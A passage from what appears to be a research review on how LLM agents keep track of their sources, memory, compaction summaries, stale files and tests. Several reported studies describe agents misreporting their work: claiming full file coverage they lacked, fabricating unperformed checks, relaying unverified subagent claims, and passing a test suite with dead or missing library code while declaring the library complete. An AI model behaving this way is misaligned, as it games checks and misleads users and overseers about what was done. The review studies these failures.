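Psychologists have long studied a similar ability in people, called reality monitoring, which is telling whether a memory came from the outside world or from one's own imagination. People seem to judge by the quality of the memory, since something they saw tends to come with sensory detail and something they imagined comes with traces of the thinking that produced it. They make systematic mistakes, often remembering a word they imagined as one that somebody showed them. Researchers have linked more serious failures to hallucinations and delusions.

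*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test from this research for six open-weight models: four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. In half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to come up with the second. In both cases, it then had to judge whether it had been given the second word or had come up with it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

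The researchers arranged the conversation in three ways. In the first, the model did everything in a single reply. In the second, it took the same steps over four consecutive turns. In the third, delayed version, it worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about their sources.

When asked immediately, every model correctly identified all the words it had generated. Models made more mistakes with supplied words. When the steps were spread over four turns, accuracy ranged from 100% for Llama 3.3 70B to 47.9% for the smaller Gemma 3. Many errors began when a model miscopied the supplied word, which made it much more likely to name the wrong source. The perfect score on self-generated words is also partly due to a general tendency to answer "mine".

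After the delay, the pattern reversed. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the supplied ones. The score for supplied words was high partly because the models called so many words external, including 62% of their own. Most models could barely tell the two kinds apart, although Llama 3.3 70B still did so fairly well.

In half of the delayed runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. With feedback, accuracy rose to 56.7% for self-generated words and fell to 56.5% for supplied ones. The average stayed at about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Feedback therefore stopped the models from favouring "external" but did little to help them tell the sources apart.

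With feedback, the smaller Gemma 3 gave the wrong source more often than chance, so it still had some information about the source but attached the wrong label to it. Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate in the shorter conversations, but it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its confidence scored 0.34 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information and 1 means that it perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Across all the models, confidence after the delay barely predicted whether a particular answer was correct. Feedback also made the models miscopy supplied words more often.

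The delay was only more turns in the same conversation, so in principle the models could still look up the answer. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default, and any conversation longer than that would have lost its earliest words. The models are also small by current standards, and the task is artificial. Opening a file leaves a path, a tool call and often hundreds of lines of text, which should be easier to trace than a single word. The study is good evidence that success right after an event does not guarantee success later in the same conversation, but a working agent probably wouldn't show a drop of the same size.

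### Words the model did not choose

A role marker can also misidentify who wrote something. Some interfaces let a developer write the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling), and the developer's words then appear under the assistant role. In 2025 experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used prefilling to test whether Anthropic's models can recognise words as their own.

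Lindsey had a model read a sentence and give the word that came to mind. He then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models typically called the word an accident, even though it appeared under their own role label.

A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" does not fit. To test whether it did more than that, Lindsey repeated the test but added the pattern of internal activity for "bread" while the model processed the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the same pattern after the prefilled answer had no such effect. The model therefore used internal states from before the answer to decide whether the answer was its own.

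It is debatable whether this counts as introspection. Any model that predicts text well has to track what should come next, even to recognise a typing error in somebody else's writing, and comparing "bread" with a stored expectation does not require a concept of oneself. The result matters for an agent's reports either way, because it shows that a model's internal states can contain evidence about authorship that the role markers lack.

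In the other main experiment, Lindsey asked models to detect such additions directly. The prompt told them that a researcher might inject a "thought", and they had to say whether they noticed one. An answer counted only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to notice one.

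To succeed in this test, a model must notice that something has happened and identify what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these abilities separately by repeating the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. When they injected a concept at the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Three-quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected.

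The disturbance itself caused some of the "yes" answers. At one of the better settings, Qwen also agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore rely on the layers where the model reported an injection in itself clearly more often than it agreed with these control claims. They conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify what it is.

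Training may overcome this limit. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to identify 71.2% of concepts not used in training. Without such training, a vague signal would be of little use to an agent. It might prompt the agent to recheck a file review, but it would not show which file the agent had skipped.

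### Evidence from the context and knowledge from training

Some of what a model writes comes from its training and has no source in the transcript. For example, an agent that knows a popular software library can describe one of the library's files without opening it, and the description may well be right.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models answer from memory while citing documents. For example, a model might read several passages that date an event to 1982 and answer "1982" with a citation. The researchers then change the date to 1955 throughout the passages and ask again. The model is following the passages if it now answers "1955" and relying on memory if it still answers "1982".

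Across six models with up to 15 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from memory. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of these answers, about as often as to answers taken from the passages. The cited passage could not support them because it now contained a different date. Automatic citation checkers, which test whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

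The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% for shifts of two to five years and 17.6% for shifts of more than a century. A model has good reason to reject an absurd date, so some of these cases probably show distrust of the altered passage, and the model may have used the original passage well. In about a quarter of its cases, the same model gave the altered date, stated the date it remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong, so it could evidently distinguish the passage from its memory.

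This means an agent may open and cite a file without basing its claim on what the file says. A possible example is the model in Smyth and colleagues' test that restated a faulty proof step in its textbook form.

One could simply ask the model where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what such a reply depends on, using four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the expected results were:

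| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

In most conditions, 92–100% of the runs matched this pattern. The researchers then tested how the models produced their reports. As a model reads each token, it computes internal values, which the software caches for use in processing later tokens. The values for a word depend on the text before it, so "Paris" has different values after a sentence about France than after one about snow.

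When asked where an answer had come from, the models relied on a trace they had left while answering and did not reread the document. If they had reread it, changing the document after the answer should have changed their reports. Afendulev and colleagues removed the document's stored values or replaced them with those of another document, and no report changed. They then left the document alone and replaced the stored values of the question and answer with those from another run, which had the same wording but a different document. Every report now matched the run that the values came from.

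This is some of the best evidence against the claim that models have no usable internal record of their sources. A model that keeps nothing between calls can still have such a record, because it recomputes essentially the same values when it receives the same text. But if the harness removes the document and the model processes the remaining text afresh, the new values will no longer reflect the document.

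The experiments do not show whether the trace records that a relevant document was present, that the model used it, or both. In the run with the true sentence about Paris, the model could answer without the document, so it may have reported "document" only because the document was there. An agent could answer "Did you read this file?" from a record that the file was present, but it would need a record of what the model used to answer "Does your claim rest on this file?" Afendulev and colleagues also used only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report. Replacing the document and copying in stored values gave nearly the same results with Wikipedia paragraphs as with single sentences, but they did not test how reliable such reports are in ordinary document searches.

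Measuring use from outside the model is also difficult. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method that finds internal differences between texts a model was trained on and texts it was not, but the differences appear only in aggregate and cannot show where a single answer came from. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods. The best one measures how much the context changes the model's prediction of the disputed word. It worked moderately well, but mainly by detecting what the model had already learned.

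### Why a missing file is hard to notice

In all the tests so far, the content in question was in the model's context. An unread file is a different problem because the model cannot examine its contents. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed how much harder it can be to identify missing content. They gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes, and both versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

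The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false alarms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into the poems, all three models they tested scored about 99.5 at finding them.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model scores earlier tokens for relevance and combines information from those that score highly. An inserted line has tokens that can score highly, but a deleted line leaves none, and the lines on either side look normal. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in each gap.

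| Model | Lines removed without a trace | Gaps marked "missing line" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The table gives the models' scores without extended reasoning. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help under almost any theory. The models date from early 2025, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. Newer evidence also fits the explanation, though, as GPT-5.2 was much better at reporting broken browsing tools than missing images.

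An agent that has listed a folder is in a slightly better position than a model looking for a deleted line, because the names of the unread files are in its context. The unread files are those whose names appear there but whose contents do not. The model can confirm that it has read client.py by finding just one passage from that file, but to discover that it has not read legacy.py, it has to search its context for the file's contents and infer from finding none that they are absent. A complete check repeats this search for every listed file, which means 240 searches in OverclaimBench's proof review.

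A model could do this in writing by copying out the list of names and marking each one "read" or "not read". Every absence would then become a token that later steps can attend to, but this requires more text. In AbsenceBench, models that reasoned at length before answering typically wrote several times the length of the document, possibly because they were reconstructing it line by line. Two models tested with and without this reasoning improved by an average of only 7.9% when they used it.

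The comparison also depends on N being complete. If the agent never listed a subfolder, the files inside it are missing from both sets, and rereading the context won't reveal them. The agent can also mistake part of a file for the whole. In the earlier example, the notice that the tool had cut worker.py short works like the "missing line" marker. Without it, worker.py would look like a complete 400-line file.

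Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that carries over to files, an agent that skipped three files out of a hundred would be less likely to notice than one that skipped half. The OverclaimBench results don't settle this, because its agents claimed complete reviews about equally often regardless of what share they had read.

Confusion about sources can also hide the fact that content is missing. Suppose the agent wrote in its notes, before opening anything, that legacy.py probably sets the timeout to 30 seconds like the other files. If it later searched its context for legacy.py's timeout, it would find that sentence, and only the assistant role would show that it was a guess. If the agent had saved its guess to a file and opened that file, as some agents in Guo and colleagues' tests did, the same words would appear under the tool role, just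 as the contents of legacy.py would.

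## What happens to evidence when history is summarised, stored or passed on

After a long run, an agent may have to write its report without the original tool calls, using a summary, notes it saved days earlier or a subagent's account. The report's accuracy then depends on what these sources include from the original calls.

### How compaction works

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes summarisation in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Codex has a token threshold for each model, set below the model's maximum context length. When a run crosses the threshold, the harness sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, which then replaces the history in every later call. Claude Code first tries measures that take less computation, such as shortening large tool outputs, which removes file contents but can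 leave the calls that fetched them.

The full log usually stays in storage, but the model no longer receives it. Summarising the full log afresh for every user request would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens of history to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. Agents therefore keep the old summary, and the next compaction summarises it along with whatever has happened since. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

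Work that changes something outside the context, such as an edit to a file, survives compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that agents got better at coding tasks but worse at search tasks at later compactions, and suggests that this is partly because the two kinds of task keep their progress in different places. Reading a file does not normally change it, so the only record of what an agent has read is in its history.

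Tirmazi and colleagues tested how well a summary preserves which items were on a list. They put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item had been on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction itself. Asking an agent whether it opened a particular file is the same kind of question. However, OverclaimBench's proof review has only 240 files, and a summary could easily list their names, so lack of space isn't the main obstacle at that size. If the agent can recover the filenames by listing the folder, recording one of six statuses for each file takes 240 × log₂ 6 ≈ 620 bits, or less than 80 bytes.

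### Where each status disappears

Suppose an agent has to review files A and B and run a test. It opens A, sees B's name in a folder listing and does not run the test. Its final report reads "Reviewed A and B; tests fine". Three small changes in wording could produce that report.

| Stage | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Opened A; listed B; test not run | Nothing yet |
| Agent's own note | Looked at A and B; test not run | B's status disappears, because "looked at" covers both reading and listing |
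| First compaction | Looked at A and B; no test failures | The test's status disappears, because a test that never ran has no failures |
| Second compaction | Reviewed A and B; tests fine | Both vague statements become false ones |

A's status also becomes less precise. After the first change, nothing shows whether the agent saw the whole file, or when it saw it.

The wording is still defensible after the first compaction, but it is already too late to recover the truth from it. *KVMem* (2026) gives the general reason. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. Because summaries leave things out, there can be two different histories with

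C(H₁) = C(H₂), H₁ ≠ H₂.

Let H₁ be the transcript above, and H₂ one in which the agent read both files and the test passed. If both are summarised as "Looked at A and B; no test failures", the model has no basis for reporting differently in the two cases. The agent read B only in H₂, so either answer about whether it read B would be false in one case. A more capable model could write a better summary, but no model could tell from this one which history it came from.

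The agent can still avoid a false report by saying that it cannot tell, or by reopening B. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that models often don't go back to the files, because when a summary gets most things right, they treat it as complete.

### Agents that adopt a summary's conclusions

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a case in which compaction reversed a conclusion. A Qwen3.8-27B agent was working on a program that added stray spaces and line breaks to copied text. It found that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so. After compaction, which happened before the agent had written the code, it told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

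The researchers restarted the session many times from just before compaction. The agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs with compaction switched off, and in 13 of 35 runs with an ordinary summary written by the model.

The summariser never received the agent's reasoning, the only place the agent had stated its decision. In 26 of the 35 summaries, the summariser wrote flatly that the interception could not be done. Some agents then treated this as their own finding. One wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to intercept the copy, although it had concluded the opposite.

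Most of these agents knew that they were working from a second-hand account, since 31 of the 35 mentioned the compaction, the summary or earlier work reported to them. Twelve doubted a particular claim and checked it, but the claim was almost always about trailing spaces, which a quick test could settle. Even so, the agents did not track where each claim in the account had come from.

The false conclusion may not have caused the failures. Among the Qwen runs, the summary's account of the interception had no clear link to the outcome. With GPT-6.1 Terra, every summary described the investigation as finished, and none of the 20 runs kept the plan. The study covers a single session, so it shows that compaction can do this, but not how often.

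Woolford and Suzuki also tested their own compaction method. It keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible prose word for word, but removes tool outputs and reasoning. The agent is told what was removed and instructed to treat earlier statements as claims that may need checking. With this method, the Qwen agent kept its plan in 24 of 35 runs. Without the guidance, it did so in 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the guidance affected what agents looked up in the stored history. With it, 8 of 37 look-ups concerned earlier decisions or the design, compared with none of 37 without it. Claude Code gives its model some similar guidance, including a warning that the summary may be out of date and directions to the full transcript.

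### Which hedges survive compression

An agent could try to protect a status such as "test not run" by attaching it to the claim as a hedge. But developers tune memory systems to save space and retrieve answers, and a word like "reportedly" helps with neither, so these systems tend to remove hedges. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tests which ways of writing a hedge survive.

Kwon wrote two versions of a note for each of 60 claims, with the same content in both. One version gave the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines with labels such as SOURCE and CERTAINTY. A model had to compress each note, along with seven unrelated ones, to a total of 25 or 12 words. A reader model that saw only the result then judged whether the claim appeared as an established fact, as uncertain or not at all.

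| Share of notes whose uncertainty survived | In brackets | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13.1% | 28.6% |

Kwon published a prediction before running the test on the new claims, and the result matched it. Labels clearly helped, but Haiku still dropped most hedges. In many cases it dropped the claim too, which misleads nobody. A claim that survives without its hedge is more dangerous. With a 25-word limit, this happened on Haiku to 28% of the bracketed notes and 11% of the labelled ones.

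Kwon varied the format one property at a time to find out why labels helped. Making the note longer did not help either model. Adding labels raised survival by 9.7 percentage points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Writing the uncertainty as a full sentence raised it by 12.5 points on Haiku and almost not at all on Sonnet, so testing only one model would have suggested the wrong general explanation. Labels also have a weakness when two sources disagree, because a single SOURCE field has to hold both.

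In a small pilot, repairing notes before compressing them did not work. A model restored missing hedges in eight of ten notes, usually in brackets, but the compressor removed them.

These results apply to very tight limits, and the effect was small when the compressor had more room. The claims were second-hand statements, such as which office owns a client relationship, not an agent's account of its own work. Compression may well affect a similar qualifier such as "test not run" in the same way, but Kwon did not test this.

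### Errors that settle into stored state

A false memory can do lasting damage once it loses the wording that marked it as uncertain. *FACTWASH* (2026) points out that a stored memory outlives the conversation that could have corrected it. In the *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) experiments, a single wrong memory spread to every later step of a task on all five models.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for this pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In 71 runs, this error first entered what they call task and knowledge state, which includes plans, summaries, evidence and memory. Half of the errors appeared within roughly the first fifth of the run, and in 74 runs the agents kept and reused the faulty information. About a quarter of the original errors were fabrications,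 where an agent asserted something it had not observed, such as the result of a search or check it never performed.

The runs often contained the evidence needed to correct the error. In 68 of them, an earlier message or tool result contradicted the agent's mistaken belief, but the agent acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41, the agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In another 19, the agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms at those distances as verified.

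The correction rate is low partly because the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that notices a contradiction and fixes the error may go on to succeed, which would exclude its run. Claude did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of its agreement with human annotators. However, humans had labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those the label is within one step of where Claude placed the original error.

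In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the faulty information. Typically the agent made a new plan based on the same belief as the old one, so the problem returned in another form.

### Correcting the history while the error remains

One apparent remedy is to remove mistakes from the history before the agent continues. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the mistakes' effects remain. In the first experiment, agents filled in a plan by looking up the right value for each slot. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history but not the plan, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next two or three unresolved slots the new agent got right.

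| Change to the history | Slots the agent got right |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Added a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Added a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 66% |
| Rewrote the mistake as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The last two edits both showed the agent the correct value, but only the note also showed that the plan was still wrong. In the rewritten history, the slot looked finished. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because the rewrite also made agents do worse on other slots, and by a larger amount in total.

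In the second experiment, the researchers froze runs just after an agent had written to a database. They varied whether the write had taken effect and, separately, whether the history showed a success or failure message. When the write had not taken effect, agents completed 28% of tasks after a false success message and 45% after a true failure message. When it had taken effect, they completed 49% after a true success message and 38% after a false failure message. False failure messages also led agents to repeat work. In tasks where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

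The conditions being compared differ in more than whether the information is true. The helpful note came from the user and contained the answer, and the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed. Pakhomov and colleagues also made the edits to the histories themselves and did not test a real compaction system. Even so, the results are a reason not to drop an uncorrected mistake from a summary just to keep it tidy, since the agent may need the record of the mistake to know that work remains.

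### Files that change after the agent reads them

An agent's evidence can also go out of date while its history stays the same. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads in a shop's settings that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent relies on the old text and answers that the order does not qualify.

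Let oᵢ be what the agent received when it read a resource R at step i, and C_j the context at a later step j. The observation is stale if it is still in the context but a new read would return something else:

stale(oᵢ, j) ⇔ oᵢ ∈ C_j and oᵢ ≠ read_j(R).

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by planting a false fact in a file, letting the agent read it, and then immediately restoring the true version. They did this for 40 questions from HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from several documents.

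| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| File never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| File changed, no warning | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Warning that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent had to view the change before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |

The runs with a warning test self-localisation better, because only their transcripts show that the file is out of date. Even with the warning, agents answered between 9 and 17 of the 40 questions wrongly.

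The models' accuracy depended heavily on whether they reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after a warning. When it did not reread the file, it was right in 2 of 8 cases if the warning came during its work, and in 4 of 14 if the warning came only as it tried to answer. The agent chose whether to reread, so other differences between the runs may have contributed. Some correct answers may also have come from the models' training, because the questions are public.

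Liu and colleagues built a harness that repairs or removes the old text. With it, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. But the harness does not revise summaries, plans or decisions based on that text. If compaction has already copied the shipping threshold of 100 into a summary, correcting the original file reading will not correct the summary.

An unchanged file can also become misleading when the project around it changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents whose standing instructions contained an outdated command, location or procedure. Agents silently followed the outdated instruction in two of the three cases. Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, only 2 mentioned the instruction file beforehand, so a user would have had little indication of where the path came from.

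### Work handed to subagents

When an agent delegates reading to a subagent, it has to report on files it did not read, using only the subagent's final response. A subagent might open 30 of 50 files and return only a list of problems. The main agent would then have to ask which files the subagent had opened, or guess.

Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in a separate experiment with three Claude and three GPT models. They used the same five review jobs as in their main study and ran each model 20 times per job under each of two instructions, 1,200 runs in total. One instruction required the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, and the other prohibited subagents. As before, files that a subagent touched counted towards coverage.

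| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete runs with a misleading report | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete runs that admitted the gap | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews much better. It also reduced the total number of misleading reports, because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose mainly in the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. In the GPT models, it rose from 95% to 98%.

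With or without subagents, the absence of a stated gap is weak evidence that a review is complete. We again assume that complete runs disclose no gap. Without subagents, 43% of all runs were complete, compared with 48% of those whose reports stated no gap. With subagents, the figures were 67.5% and 69%. Reports were more trustworthy with subagents almost entirely because the agents finished more reviews.

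Agents also misled users differently when they had subagents. Without subagents, every misleading report by a Claude model explicitly and falsely claimed full coverage. With subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 also produced reports that did not mention the gap in coverage. The subagent may not have told the main agent about the gap, or the main agent may have known and left it out. The coverage figures do not show which happened. The incomplete reviews may also differ between the two conditions, because agents with subagents probably completed the easier ones.

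Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in a passage of its Claude Opus 5 system card that Smyth and colleagues quote: the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An agent that does this turns "the subagent reported that it checked the files" into "the files have been checked". It could avoid the error by keeping the attribution, even if it had no time to verify the work.

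### Denying evidence that is present

Agents can also lose track of evidence they do have. In one of Woolford and Suzuki's runs, an agent searched its stored history, found only part of what it was looking for and concluded that something it had verified before compaction had "never actually been verified".

A developer reported a more direct case in August 2026. Their assistant stores past conversations in a database and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. When the developer mentioned having completed a course, the assistant replied that it had not known this and had no memory of earlier conversations. The prompt for that reply contained the developer's statement about the course from six days before, labelled as part of an earlier conversation. About twenty hours later, the same assistant mentioned its retrieved memories without being asked.

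This is one anecdote. The developer searched 88 calls in which the prompt contained memories and found one denial. The search looked for particular phrases and may have missed denials worded differently, so 1 in 88 is a minimum rate for those calls and is weak evidence of how often other systems do this.

The cause is unclear. The model may have overlooked the passage in a long prompt, or it may not have treated text supplied by a database as its own memory. It may also have used a stock phrase, especially as the developer had added "I don't know if you knew that". The developer could not rule out deliberate concealment, but considered it the least supported explanation. Moving the memories within the prompt would help test the first explanation, and relabelling them would help test the second. The developer has not yet found a way to do both without confusing their effects.

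## Knowing what has been checked and whether the evidence is enough

An agent can read every file, keep an accurate record of its reading and still reach wrong conclusions. It has to test a claim such as "the fix works" to support it, and it has to know what the test established to report the result accurately. Agents that answer questions by searching must similarly judge when they have found enough to answer.

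### What "tested" can mean

In the folder of five files, server.py should wait 30 seconds before giving up. If the agent says "I tested the server's timeout", the user can't tell whether it planned a test, ran it or saw it pass, or whether the test could have exposed a wrong timeout. Each status below leaves something unsettled.

| Status of the check | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
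| Planned | The agent writes "next, run the timeout test" | It may never run the test |
| Run | The harness runs the test and returns the output | The test may have failed, or crashed before it reached the timeout |
| Passed | The output shows no failures | The test may only check that the server starts, which it does with any timeout |
| Capable of exposing the error | The test fails if the server waits for anything other than 30 seconds | The result covers only the version and conditions tested |

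The transcript normally shows whether the agent planned and ran a test and whether the test passed. To find out whether the test could have exposed the error, someone has to ask what would have happened if the code had been wrong. One way is to break the code on purpose, for example by setting the timeout to 60 seconds, and see whether the test fails.

Capability is a matter of degree. When a test passes, the odds that the claim is true change as follows:

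odds after = odds before × P(pass | claim true) / P(pass | claim false).

If a test passes 95% of the time whether the timeout is right or wrong, the ratio of the two pass rates is 1, and a pass doesn't change the probability that the timeout is right. If the test passes 95% of the time when the timeout is right but only 5% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio is 19, and a pass raises that probability from 50% to 95%.

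An agent can fail by not checking, by running a check too weak to expose the error, or by misreporting a check. Misreporting includes claiming to have run a test it didn't run and overstating what a real test showed.

### How much an agent's own tests reveal

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' own tests with hidden ones. They built 73 tasks, with 263 stages in total, from the histories of 53 software projects. In each task, an agent builds a feature and then extends it in further stages. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent never sees the results and continues from its own code, even if that code is wrong. Ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted all the tasks.

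Agents ended 73.8% of stages on a passing self-test. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of stages where the last self-test failed. These figures imply that agents ended on a passing self-test in about 77% of the stages they got right and 70% of those they got wrong, so the ratio in the formula above is only about 1.1.

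Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, passed the hidden tests at almost the same rate whether its final self-test had passed (68.6% of stages) or failed (68.1%). The agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended 97.3% of its stages on a passing self-test, and about half of those stages passed the hidden tests.

The tests may still have helped while the agents worked. An agent that keeps editing until its tests pass will remove many of the errors those tests can detect, so the remaining errors will mostly be ones the tests miss. Passing the tests at the end is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct.

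Narrow testing is not the whole explanation either. In 68.4% of stages, the agent's checks exercised every acceptance requirement in the specification. These stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks exercised only some requirements. A test can exercise the right behaviour and still expect the wrong result. If an agent misreads a requirement, it may well write both the code and the test to fit that misreading, and the test will then pass even though the code is wrong.

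To see whether the agents could have written better tests, the first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the agent had access to the information it needed to write a better test. The first expectation that the code failed to meet was explicitly stated in the specifications in 34 stages, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the project's starting code in 14.

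In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before it started. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321. Some of the explanations may have been right, since many of these stages passed the hidden tests, but the agents mostly presented them as findings without having checked.

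Agents also rarely noticed their earlier mistakes, missing the earlier error in 94.9% of stages that followed a failed stage. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. Passing self-tests were especially misleading after a failed stage, when only 24.5% of the stages that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests. Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages succeeded, but only 28.5% of complete features did.

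In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile, often because the agent's code used a wrong or missing name. The specifications gave many of those names, so these are still errors, but they do not all show that a feature worked badly. Wang and colleagues relied on three models to label the agents' behaviour. In 56 of 60 sampled stages, a human reviewer agreed with the labels for whether the agent had noticed earlier errors.

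### Passing every test without delivering the work

Better tests do not remove the problem if they check something other than what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to recreate an interactive data table in a different web framework and deliver it as a reusable library that other developers could build into their own applications. A hidden suite of 222 tests checked whether the new table behaved like the original.

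The tests could only operate a table on a running web page, so they needed a small demo application to display it. An agent could therefore pass the tests without using the library, by putting the required behaviour directly into the demo.

The researchers ran two versions of GitHub's Copilot coding agent, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and one with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see which passed, but not read the test code. After each run, the researchers traced where the code implemented four of the table's functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating the grid. They classed a function as dead if the library implemented it but the demo used its own copy, and as absent if the library did not implement it.

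| Agent and access to tests | Runs | Tests passed out of 222 | Runs with a dead or absent library function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access | 3 | 165–189 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, no access | 3 | 148–173 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, access | 6 | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, access | 6 | 161–222 | 5 |

Without the tests, agents built real but incomplete libraries. Agents given the tests scored almost perfectly, but in seven of their twelve runs at least part of the requested library was dead code or missing. The run that scored 161 was an exception. Its agent never ran the tests it had been given, and it built a real library.

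To confirm which library functions were dead, the researchers replaced them with code that did nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. The tests could detect wrong behaviour on the page but not whether the demo used the library.

The agents' closing messages did not mention the difference. One GPT-5.5 run reported that it had implemented the table's components and that the tests had passed, although all its code was in a single application file and there was no library. Another planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", then declared the library complete.

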